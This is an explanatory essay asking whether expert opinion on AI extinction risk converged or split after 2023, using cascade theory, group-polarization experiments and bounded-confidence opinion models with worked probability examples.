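# Did AI risk opinion in 2023 converge or split into camps?

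## The 2023 surge in AI risk attention and the question it raises

Between late 2022 and the end of 2023, warnings that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction spread beyond specialists and became a subject for newspapers, legislatures and heads of government. Some of the best-known researchers in the field issued or endorsed those warnings, while others of similar standing rejected them. Social scientists have two well-developed accounts of how opinion changes in a surge like this. People either copy each other and end up agreeing, or sort into opposed groups that grow more certain. The accounts predict different patterns of opinion on AI risk, and by late 2026 we can check them against surveys, recorded debates and polls.

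The main events took place within about a year. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which soon set growth records, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). In March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. The same month the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, left Google and began to warn about them, according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. On 30 May the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief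 AI scientist, dismissed the threat as "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). In November the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### Extinction risk and p(doom)

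Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People in the field informally call a person's estimate of this chance their p(doom). The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in careful reasoning, and reached a wider audience in 2023.

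Estimates of the probability of "doom" are harder to compare than they look. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes the word as a catch-all for paths ranging from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that the term combines AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, which may have quite different probabilities. For example, in April 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, put roughly 50% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover.

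Estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported in September 2026. Other estimates cover a century or give no period. Estimates also depend on what a person assumes everyone else will do. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that one person may have a high p(doom) because they think catastrophe is mostly unpreventable, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. Those two people would disagree on nearly every practical question despite reporting the same number.

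Some of the apparent disagreement about extinction risk, and some of the apparent agreement, arises because people are answering different questions. The numbers are still useful, because differing definitions could easily explain a gap between 10% and 20% but almost certainly not one between 10% and one in ten million.

### Four researchers

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks central to computing, according to the citation reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Deep neural networks are programs that learn from data using many layers of simple connected units, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems rely on them. At the time, Hinton was at the University of Toronto, Bengio at the University of Montreal and its research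 institute Mila, and LeCun at New York University and Facebook. Hinton later won a Nobel Prize in physics.

In 2023 Bengio, Hinton and LeCun divided over AI risk. Bengio co-signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, about a month before Hinton left Google. Bengio and Hinton then signed the extinction statement, but LeCun did not, as IT Brew noted in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They remain divided. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

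Andrew Ng, the fourth recurring figure in this debate, helped start the research group Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. He told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century, and that large companies hype the fear to get rules that keep out new competitors. Constantin (2026) recounts that testimony in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* and finds that the wording had hardly changed three years later.

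A gap in expertise can't explain the disagreement among the four. All of them know how neural networks work, and all had access to much the same public evidence in 2023. An outsider who wants to defer to the experts therefore has to decide which ones to follow, or how to combine their opinions. Knowing how they formed those opinions helps with that decision.

### Copying, division, or not much change

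The first possibility is that people copied one another. A researcher unsure about extinction risk might see Hinton and Bengio sign a statement, reason that they probably know something, and sign too. The next researcher sees a longer list of names and has even more reason to follow. Others may sign, or stay quiet about their doubts, because dissent has become awkward. Economists and legal scholars call this a cascade. If one happened in 2023, opinions should have moved closer together over the following years, as doubters became fewer or stopped speaking up.

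The second expectation is that the same publicity would instead push researchers apart. Worried researchers would talk mostly to each other, as would skeptics, and each side would hear its own arguments repeated and the other side's in their weakest form. After a few years, the two camps would be further apart and less willing to change their minds. Theories of polarization predict this, and the long quarrel among the Turing laureates looks like an example.

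A third possibility is that most opinions barely moved. Journalists and politicians began asking about extinction in 2023, and people may have answered with views they had held for years or had formed once and then kept. The surge would then have changed whose opinions were heard but left the distribution of opinion roughly the same. Ng's steady wording fits this possibility well, but it also fits a camp that had already hardened by 2023. A few quotations from famous people, however consistent, therefore can't show which of the three possibilities is right.

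### Why the pattern matters for anyone reading expert opinion

People often cite the number of experts who have endorsed a warning as a reason to believe it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked when a novice should trust one supposed expert over another, and considered agreement from additional experts as one possible reason. Lahno explains in *Challenging the Majority Rule* that, for Goldman, more experts add credibility if their judgments are sufficiently reliable and independent of each other.

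Endorsements of a warning are stronger evidence when researchers make them independently. If each researcher, judging alone, is twice as likely to endorse a correct warning as a mistaken one, ten independent endorsements multiply the odds that the warning is correct by 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of the ten signed because the first did, and would have done so whether or not the warning was correct, all ten signatures together only double the odds.

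People rarely copy opinions so blindly, and David Coady raised a related objection in *When experts disagree* (2006). Coady agreed with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argued that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. The principle could fail here because a researcher who follows Hinton has chosen him over LeCun, perhaps after years of reading both, and that choice carries some information. It probably carries much less than a fresh look at the evidence would, so a cascade would still make a long signature list weaker evidence, though stronger than a single name.

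If opinion is split, averaging the estimates is misleading. Hinton's personal estimate of the odds that AI kills everyone is above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If we use 50% for Hinton and one in 10 million for Ng, and ignore that the two may have had different periods in mind, the ordinary mean is 25%. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for very small probabilities, is about 0.02%. Neither researcher believes anything near either figure, and the choice of method changes the result by a factor of more than a thousand. A policymaker would learn more from the two positions and the reasons behind them than from an average.

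If opinions hardly moved, the surge is weak evidence about extinction risk. An outsider could infer from it that the subject had become newsworthy. Experts' beliefs before the surge, and their reasons for them, would matter more than how many experts voiced those beliefs in 2023.

### Attention, speech and spread

Attention to AI risk is easier to measure than belief, and the two are easily confused. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) applies frame semantics, a method that classifies words by the kind of situation they evoke, to news coverage of AI. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 2.19% after it. This increase of about a quarter started from a low base, but it is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of that size. Mentions of "AI risks" that didn't specify what was at risk also became more common. These changes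 in coverage don't show what readers concluded. Similarly, the Bletchley Declaration brought governments' attention to catastrophic harm, but it does not contain the word "extinction".

Attention to a belief can also grow through people who mock it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, published a post accusing AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Constantin writes that the post reached 150 million views and that within days tech workers had turned its format into a joke, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones. Their parodies copied the post but do not show that they agreed with it.

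People's public statements may also differ from their private views. When Hinton left Google, he told the BBC that he "can now just speak freely" about the dangers, which implies that he had felt less free before. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to the extinction statement that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Supporters who announced the statement on a forum for effective altruists, in *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinions. If they were right that people had found these concerns hard to voice, some of the apparent conversions of 2023 were people saying publicly what they already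 believed.

Ng's charge against the large companies implies a gap in the opposite direction, with executives professing more fear than they feel because fear is good for business. Both gaps could exist at once, in different people. Hinton, unusually, has described his own gap. In 2024 he explained that he thinks the risk is above 50% but usually says 10% to 20%, because other people whose opinions he respects think it is lower. This is reasonable, but his public figure already reflects his colleagues' opinions, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts those opinions twice.

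How concerned people are is separate from how much they disagree. Ten researchers who all put extinction risk at 10% have the same average as ten of whom five say 0% and five say 20%. But the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is zero in the first group and 10 percentage points in the second. If all twenty became 5 points more worried, both averages would rise to 15% and neither spread would change. Opinion converges when the spread shrinks and polarizes when it grows, most clearly when views gather around two separate peaks with few people in between. A reported rise in concern about AI is therefore compatible with convergence, polarization, or neither.

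### Prominent figures, ordinary researchers and the public

The evidence comes from three populations, which may show different patterns. The first is prominent figures, such as laureates, company heads and well-known critics. Their statements are public and dated, so changes of mind are easy to trace. But they are an unrepresentative sample, since researchers with strong opinions are more likely than indifferent ones to sign a letter or get a call from a journalist. Many of these figures also have companies or reputations at stake.

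Ordinary AI researchers, who publish in the field but seldom appear in the news, are a better guide to what the profession thinks, but news readers can easily misjudge their views. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, describes an experiment by a researcher named Koehler, who showed people numerical summaries of expert opinion on economic questions. On one question 93 experts agreed, 2 disagreed and 5 were uncertain; on another the split was 38, 36 and 27. Participants who saw these figures and also read a comment from one expert on each side had much more trouble telling the lopsided questions from the contested ones. An article that quotes Hinton and then LeCun also presents one expert from each side, usually without figures showing how many experts hold each view.

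The distinction matters because a dispute between two famous people is compatible with almost any distribution of opinion in their field. Around 97% of climate researchers endorse human-caused warming. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* distinguishes this kind of consensus, in which a minority reject the theory or are unsure, from unanimity, in which virtually nobody disagrees. A field with a few holdouts is not split into two camps. LeCun and Ng could be holdouts, spokesmen for half the field or something in between, and only surveys of the thousands of researchers who are not famous can show which.

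The third population is the general public, which learns about AI risk mostly through news and social media. The public also interprets risk estimates differently from researchers. Axios observes that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane or a drug. Americans were also souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers before extinction became a mainstream topic. Public worry about AI could therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with Hinton or LeCun, and a poll that measures only general concern would not show which reasons were responsible.

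## How cascades bring opinions together

Two economics papers published in 1992 separately showed how sensible people can all make a choice that most of them have reason to doubt. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They arrive one at a time. From general knowledge, they all know there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes into A.

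The second person can infer from that choice that the first person's tip favored A. That tip cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by general knowledge and picks A too. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and he reasons as she did. All hundred people eat at A, although their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

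Everyone in the queue reasons well. The second person does what is best for her, but by ignoring her tip she hides it from everyone behind her. If she had acted on it, the third person would have known about a tip for B, added his own, and gone to B, as would everyone after him. Banerjee calls this harm to the people behind her the "herd externality".

### The two-choice case

The second paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), introduced the term "informational cascade". An informational cascade is a sequence in which people rationally follow what others did and ignore their own evidence. The simplest version of the paper's model has two choices, which makes the probabilities easy to work out.

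Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to sign a warning about AI risk. Before any evidence is considered, the warning is equally likely to be correct or mistaken. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer with probability p, where p is more than one half. Each sees every earlier decision but not the evidence behind it.

The first researcher follows her own evidence, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he flips a coin. When the first two make opposite choices, the third learns nothing on balance and follows her own evidence, as the first did. When they make the same choice, the third copies them even if her own evidence points the other way.

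Suppose the warning is in fact correct. The first two researchers both sign if the first has accurate evidence and the second either has accurate evidence too or has misleading evidence and a coin that lands on "sign". The probability of this correct cascade is

p × [p + (1−p)/2] = p(p+1)/2.

By the same reasoning, both refuse, which starts a wrong cascade, with probability

(1−p) × [(1−p) + p/2] = (1−p)(2−p)/2.

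They make opposite choices with the remaining probability, p(1−p).

With p = 0.6, these probabilities are 48%, 28% and 24%. The third researcher is right to copy the first two signatures even when her own evidence points against the warning. Two signatures are 48/28, or about 1.7, times as likely if the warning is correct as if it is mistaken, while her evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the warning is mistaken. Together, they give a 53% probability that the warning is correct, so she signs. Since she would sign whatever her evidence, later researchers can't infer it from her signature, and the fourth and the thousandth face the same calculation she did.

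If the first two split, the next two start again with the same probabilities. A correct cascade eventually forms 48/(48+28), or about 63%, of the time, and a wrong one about 37%. The chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is below 0.1%. More accurate evidence makes wrong cascades less likely, but they remain fairly common.

| Accuracy of each person's evidence (p) | Correct cascade after two people | Wrong cascade after two people | No cascade yet | Correct cascade in the long run |
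|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 72.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 94% |

A researcher whose evidence is 60% accurate would be right 60% of the time if she ignored everyone else. Watching the others raises that to only about 63%. If 101 such researchers instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time.

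### Why these cascades break easily

A cascade makes people's choices uniform, but it leaves their beliefs almost as far apart as before. In the example, the third researcher and all later ones sign. Those with evidence against the warning think it is 53% likely to be correct, compared with 40% on their own evidence alone. Those with evidence for it think it is 72% likely, compared with 60%. The gap has shrunk only from 20 points to about 19. Copying could therefore lead many researchers in a field to sign while barely reducing the spread of answers in a survey that asks for probabilities.

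Because the followers are nearly indifferent, a little news can end the cascade. Suppose someone publishes a finding against the warning that is also only 60% reliable. A researcher whose own evidence is negative now puts the probability at 43% and refuses to sign, while one with positive evidence still signs. Choices reveal private evidence again, so the cascade is over. This happens whether three people or three million had signed before the finding, because signatures after the second carried no information. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence is enough to end a cascade.

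Regular public news also pushes the group towards the right answer. When private evidence is 75% accurate, a sequence of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release of equally accurate evidence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The paper also gives a possible real example of a reversal. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse, although it yielded three times as much.

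This fragility depends on people knowing how little evidence the crowd's behaviour provides. Someone who mistakes a thousand signatures for a thousand independent judgments would need far stronger evidence to change their mind.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Six participants then took turns. Each looked privately at one ball from the chosen urn, which was then put back, and announced which urn they thought it came from. This private evidence was right two-thirds of the time. Everyone heard the earlier guesses, and a correct guess earned money.

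In 56 rounds of the main version of the experiment, the earlier guesses gave someone good reason to ignore their own ball. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73%, and some settled on the wrong urn. So people do follow others against their own evidence, though less reliably than perfectly rational participants would.

The setting strongly favoured the theory, however. Participants knew what was in both urns, so they knew exactly how reliable everyone else's evidence was. An AI researcher who sees Hinton's name on a statement has to guess how good his evidence is and whether he formed his view independently of the other signatories. An experiment with six people in a line also can't show how long a cascade would last in a field of thousands.

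Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with one another. Substantial cascades also formed in that version. It is closer to public life, where people often have reasons to agree that are unrelated to being right.

### Availability cascades and hidden doubt

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined these two motives in a theory of public scares. The theory starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, examples of it become easier to recall, so the danger seems more plausible and more people talk about it. An availability cascade is this self-reinforcing spread of a belief, which becomes more plausible and riskier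 to dispute as people repeat it.

In the informational part of an availability cascade, people who know little about a chemical or a technology come to believe it is dangerous because they assume their worried neighbours know something. In the reputational part, people voice the apparent majority view to protect their standing, whatever they privately think. If most people seem to believe that a chemical is poisoning children, for example, doubters may keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming callous.

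Sincere belief and feigned agreement strengthen each other. Suppose two people sincerely say a site is dangerous, and a third, who doubts it, agrees to avoid criticism. A fourth person sees three worried people and becomes worried herself, though she might have stayed calm if she had known about the third person's doubts. Her worry is sincere, but it rests partly on his pretence. Kuran and Sunstein argue that such doubts can eventually disappear altogether, because people stop hearing them and stop thinking of them.

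Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who publicise striking cases in the hope of starting a cascade. The term doesn't imply dishonesty, and Kuran and Sunstein say that many of them, perhaps most, believe in the dangers they describe and that their campaigns sometimes draw overdue attention to neglected problems. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute fit the description, since both set out to make concern about AI more visible. So would a company or investor who publicised cases of harmful overregulation to make people more skeptical of the warnings.

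One of the article's cases is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from early animal tests to estimate that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim with a backdrop of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Other media repeated the story, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

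The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but its first correction came after demand for apples had collapsed. Kuran and Sunstein argue that officials had little to gain by urging calm, because they risked looking careless about children's lives. Some scientists still defended the original alarm as sound, and a belief that spreads through a cascade may still be true.

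Reputational pressure in AI could have worked in either direction. If worried researchers had kept quiet before 2023, as the preamble to the extinction statement suggests, speaking up became less risky once famous colleagues had done so. Later, in circles where concern had become normal, doubters may have kept quiet instead. In both cases, the opinions people stated publicly would move much further than the ones they held privately. Anonymous surveys are therefore better evidence of belief than signatures and interviews.

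Visible dissent weakens this kind of pressure. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after his assistants had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group, but far fewer did when even one assistant disagreed. In 2023 anyone who doubted the extinction warnings could point to LeCun. Doubting them in public may have been uncomfortable in some laboratories, but not unthinkable in the field as a whole.

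### Local cascades can run in opposite directions

A cascade spreads only as far as people observe and care about one another. Kuran and Sunstein note that a society divided into separate communities can have several local cascades at once, each confined to one group. Their clearest example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion. Parts of the American legal community came to see it as another *Brown v. Board of Education*, the admired 1954 ruling against school segregation. Others saw it as another *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 ruling against limits on working hours that many lawyers regard as a serious mistake. Lawyers damaged their reputations by attacking *Roe* in the first camp and by defending it in the second. Kuran and Sunstein add that people also choose which camp to join, so copying can't explain all the agreement within a camp.

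In the two-choice model, separate groups can easily end up on opposite sides. If two groups can't see each other's decisions and everyone in both has evidence that is 60% accurate, each group has a 63% chance of ending up right and a 37% chance of ending up wrong. The chance that they end up on opposite sides is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%. This can happen even if the groups have the same values and equally good information, because different people happened to speak first.

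Experiments with online music offer some support. Researchers ran several separate copies of a music site, and participants could see which songs earlier visitors to their copy had downloaded. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) report in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that song rankings were only weakly correlated across the copies. A song's popularity depended heavily on what the first visitors to each copy happened to choose.

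In AI, researchers at a safety institute might copy Hinton and Bengio while researchers at a company that builds open models copy LeCun. Opinion would then converge within each group and could diverge between them. The result would look much like group polarization, in which discussion makes a like-minded group more extreme, but the mechanism is different. So a cascade theory predicts that the whole field will agree only if researchers mostly watch the same people. The publicity of 2023 made them more likely to watch the same well-known people, because nearly everyone in the field saw what Hinton and LeCun said.

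### How well the theory fits AI risk

Signing an open letter is the part of the AI debate that most resembles the two-choice model, but the model assumes that people see refusals as well as endorsements. The extinction statement listed only the people who signed it, so a reader couldn't tell whether an absent researcher had refused, had never seen it or hadn't got around to signing. Readers who didn't allow for this would overestimate how much researchers agreed, and would have more reason to copy the signatories than the model implies.

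Most opinions about extinction risk are matters of degree, which makes blind copying less likely. A researcher whose own evidence is reassuring can say 12% even if respected colleagues say 20%, and others can then infer something about her evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that when choices respond to every small difference in private evidence, cascades don't occur and people keep learning from one another.

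Rounding can bring cascades back. Suppose people may answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, each has evidence that is 70% accurate, and the penalty for an error grows with its square. The first person's best answer is 50% whatever her evidence, so she reveals nothing, and everyone after her also answers 50%. Also allowing 25% and 75% greatly reduces the typical error. But if private evidence is only 51% accurate, even 49 evenly spaced options work no better than three. This may matter for AI risk, where direct evidence is thin and people tend to give round numbers. If 10% becomes the respectable answer, many people whose evidence differs slightly may still say 10%.

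Researchers also explain their views in interviews, papers and debates. The two-choice model assumes that people see only one another's choices, which Bikhchandani and colleagues justified in 1992 partly by noting that actions can be more credible than words. But a listener can check an argument in a way she can't check a signature. If people could see all of one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right answer. Explanation therefore weakens the model's prediction that researchers copy one another but strengthens its prediction that they converge.

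New evidence also breaks cascades, so an agreement in 2023 that rested only on who signed first should have been fragile as new AI systems and safety research appeared. The risk itself can also change as developers build more capable systems or better safeguards, and even the possibility of change can cause swings in behaviour. In one example from the 2021 survey, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has switched, but more than a 9% chance that the crowd's choice does. Lasting agreement would need a steady run of evidence that people interpret in roughly the same way.

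The weakest point in applying the theory to AI researchers is its assumption that everyone starts from the same odds and agrees on what each piece of evidence means. Hinton and LeCun did not. A worried researcher may take a more capable chatbot as a sign that dangerous abilities are arriving early, while a skeptic may see a useful tool that still lacks those abilities. More evidence and longer explanations need not bring the two closer together, and neither has much reason to copy the other.

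People with a lot of private information often resist informational cascades, as Kuran and Sunstein note, and those who follow mostly have little information of their own. Copying should therefore have been weakest among the prominent figures, who had thought about neural networks for decades. It should have been stronger among researchers in other parts of AI who had never considered extinction risk closely, and strongest among politicians, journalists and the public, who could judge the names on a statement more easily than the arguments behind it.

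## How groups split, and how to tell a split from a cascade

When people who already lean the same way talk to one another, they usually move further in that direction, even if they would never endorse a view just because others had signed their names to it. Psychologists call this group polarization. Sunstein (2000) argued in *Deliberative Trouble?* that lawyers and political theorists had largely overlooked it.

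Group polarization happens inside one group, which starts on one side of a question and ends further out on the same side. The name is a little misleading because it suggests two poles. The group's members often finish closer together than they began. Two camps form only when groups start on opposite sides and the members of each hear mainly from one another. If all AI researchers formed one group that leaned towards concern, group polarization would make the whole field more worried and probably more united, which from outside would look a lot like a cascade.

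### Why like-minded groups move further out

A group's median opinion before discussion is the best predictor of which way it will shift, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from a 2015 book by Sunstein and Reid Hastie. This explains the mixed results of the early experiments, which asked people about risky decisions. American groups became bolder after discussing decisions such as taking a new job or escaping from a prisoner-of-war camp, and psychologists at first thought that discussion itself made people take risks. But Americans became more cautious about some other decisions, such as whether to marry, and Taiwanese participants became more cautious on many of the questions that had made Americans bolder. On those questions, the Americans, unlike the Taiwanese, had started out inclined to take the risk.

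Probability estimates shift in the same way. On a scale from 0 (no chance) to 8 (certain), a group with a median of 6 before discussion will usually settle on 7, and a group with a median of 3 will usually settle on 2.

One main cause is a one-sided pool of arguments. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people raise favour that side, and each member has heard only some of them before. For example, six researchers might each put extinction risk at 10% before considering any arguments. Each worrying argument doubles their odds, and each reassuring one halves them. Each researcher knows two worrying arguments and one reassuring one, so their estimates start the discussion at 18%. If no two of them know the same argument, they will all have heard twelve worrying arguments and six reassuring ones by the end, and their estimates will rise to 88%. If they all knew the same three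 arguments beforehand, they would learn nothing new and stay at 18%.

Moving from 18% to 88% is reasonable if the six are a fair sample of informed people, but not if they joined the group because they were already worried, since the twelve-to-six count then partly reflects who chose to join.

The other main cause is comparison with other members. A researcher may think of herself as unusually worried about AI, then find that everyone else in the room is at least as worried. To keep seeing herself that way, or to keep appearing that way to others, she has to take a more extreme view. Sunstein (2002), in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, adds that agreement makes people more confident, and that confident people take more extreme positions. In some experiments, people's views became more extreme when they merely learned that others shared them.

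If people's views moved apart because they heard one-sided arguments, hearing the other side's best arguments should make those views less extreme. If their views moved because they compared themselves with others in their group, better arguments may not help much, and their public answers should move more than their anonymous ones.

Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection against group polarization. Sunstein and Hastie describe a study of US federal judges on three-member panels. In discrimination, environmental and labour cases, Democratic appointees voted much more liberally when both colleagues were also Democratic appointees than when at least one was a Republican appointee. Republican appointees showed the same pattern in the conservative direction. But the votes were public, so we can't tell from them how far the judges' beliefs moved.

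Sometimes one side also has an advantage in the discussion itself. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand, and in 27% of cases the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any juror had started with. They suggest that people find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. If one side of the AI question is also easier to argue for, groups with only a weak lean might all drift to that side.

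### The Colorado experiment

In the best-known test with opposed groups, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They checked that the participants' politics matched their city's reputation, then put them in groups, usually of six people and always from a single city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

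Each participant first recorded an opinion on each issue alone and anonymously. The group then discussed the issues and tried to reach a joint decision. Afterwards everyone again recorded an opinion alone and anonymously.

The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs participants became more conservative. Members of the same group also became more alike in their views. Many people in the two cities held overlapping views before the discussions, but the overlap was much smaller afterwards. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that the anonymous answers moved as well as the joint decisions, so the participants weren't just pretending to agree in front of the group.

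A researcher who had surveyed only Boulder or only Colorado Springs would have correctly reported that opinion in that city was converging, even though opinion across all 63 people was diverging.

The experiment was small and measured opinions only right after the discussions, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. Asking each group for a joint decision probably added some pressure to agree. And since no group included people from both cities, the results can't show what Boulder liberals would have concluded after talking with conservatives. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many events that do mix people with different views and give them material on each side. His groups do not systematically polarize, as Sunstein (1999) acknowledges in *The Law of Group Polarization*. The Colorado result is therefore a reasonable guide to discussion in enclaves, meaning groups whose members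 mostly hear one another, but not to discussion in general. How well it applies to AI researchers depends largely on who talked to whom.

### When people listen only to those nearby

In Colorado, the experimenters chose who was in each room. Camps can also form among people who are free to talk to anyone, if they ignore opinions too far from their own. In bounded-confidence models of this process, each person holds an opinion on a continuous scale, such as a probability from 0% to 100%, and pays attention only to people whose opinions are within a fixed distance of their own, called the confidence threshold.

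Two teams developed such models independently, as Lorenz (2007) recounts in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. In the model by Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues, which came out of a project on farming and environmental policy in the European Union, two people meet at random. If their opinions lie within the threshold, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither moves. In the model by Hegselmann and Krause, everyone updates at once:

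new opinion of person i = average of all current opinions within the threshold of i's own, including i's.

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, each person averages their own estimate with all others within a set distance of it. If five researchers put extinction risk at 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% and 70%, and the distance is 20 points, the lowest three move to 10% and the highest two to 65% in one round. The two camps are then 55 points apart, so neither will ever influence the other.

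If the threshold is 52 points instead, the researchers at 10% and 15% also listen to the one at 60%, who listens to them. Their estimates then change like this:

| Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 31.2% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| 15% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| 70% | 65.0% | 37.2% | 31.2% |

The researchers who started at 5% and 70% ignore each other for two rounds. By the third, the people between them have pulled their estimates close enough together that they listen to each other. Whether the group splits depends on the 45-point gap between the researchers at 15% and 60%. Any threshold from 10 points to just under 45 produces the same two camps, and any threshold of 45 or more produces agreement at 31% or 32%.

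Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, the order of conversations matters too. With the threshold still at 52 points, if the researchers at 15% and 60% meet first, both move to 37.5%, and all five eventually agree on 32%. But if the researchers at 5% and 15% meet first, followed by those at 60% and 70%, three people end up at 10% and two at 65%, and the split is permanent. Lorenz describes a more general result, that someone who controlled who meets whom, and when, could force or prevent consensus across a wide range of thresholds.

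Larger simulations behave much like the five-person example. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, scattered 625 opinions at random across the scale. With a threshold of 1% of the scale, 38 separate opinions remained. With 15% the population ended in two camps, and with 25% everyone agreed. All three runs settled in fewer than 15 rounds. When opinions start evenly spread, Lorenz puts the lowest threshold for consensus at about 19% of the scale under the Hegselmann–Krause rule and 27% under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule.

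Lowering the threshold doesn't always produce more camps. Lorenz found a band of thresholds, below those that produce two camps, where agreement returns after a very large number of rounds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a recent review, likewise describes the change from fragmentation to consensus as irregular. People may also have different thresholds, with higher ones meaning more open minds. In one simulation, 192 people had a threshold of 20% and eight had a threshold of 40%. Two camps formed at first, but everyone eventually agreed, presumably because the eight kept passing opinions between the camps. Mixing open and closed minds can also move the final consensus far from the initial average, since open-minded people shift towards those who don't change their views.

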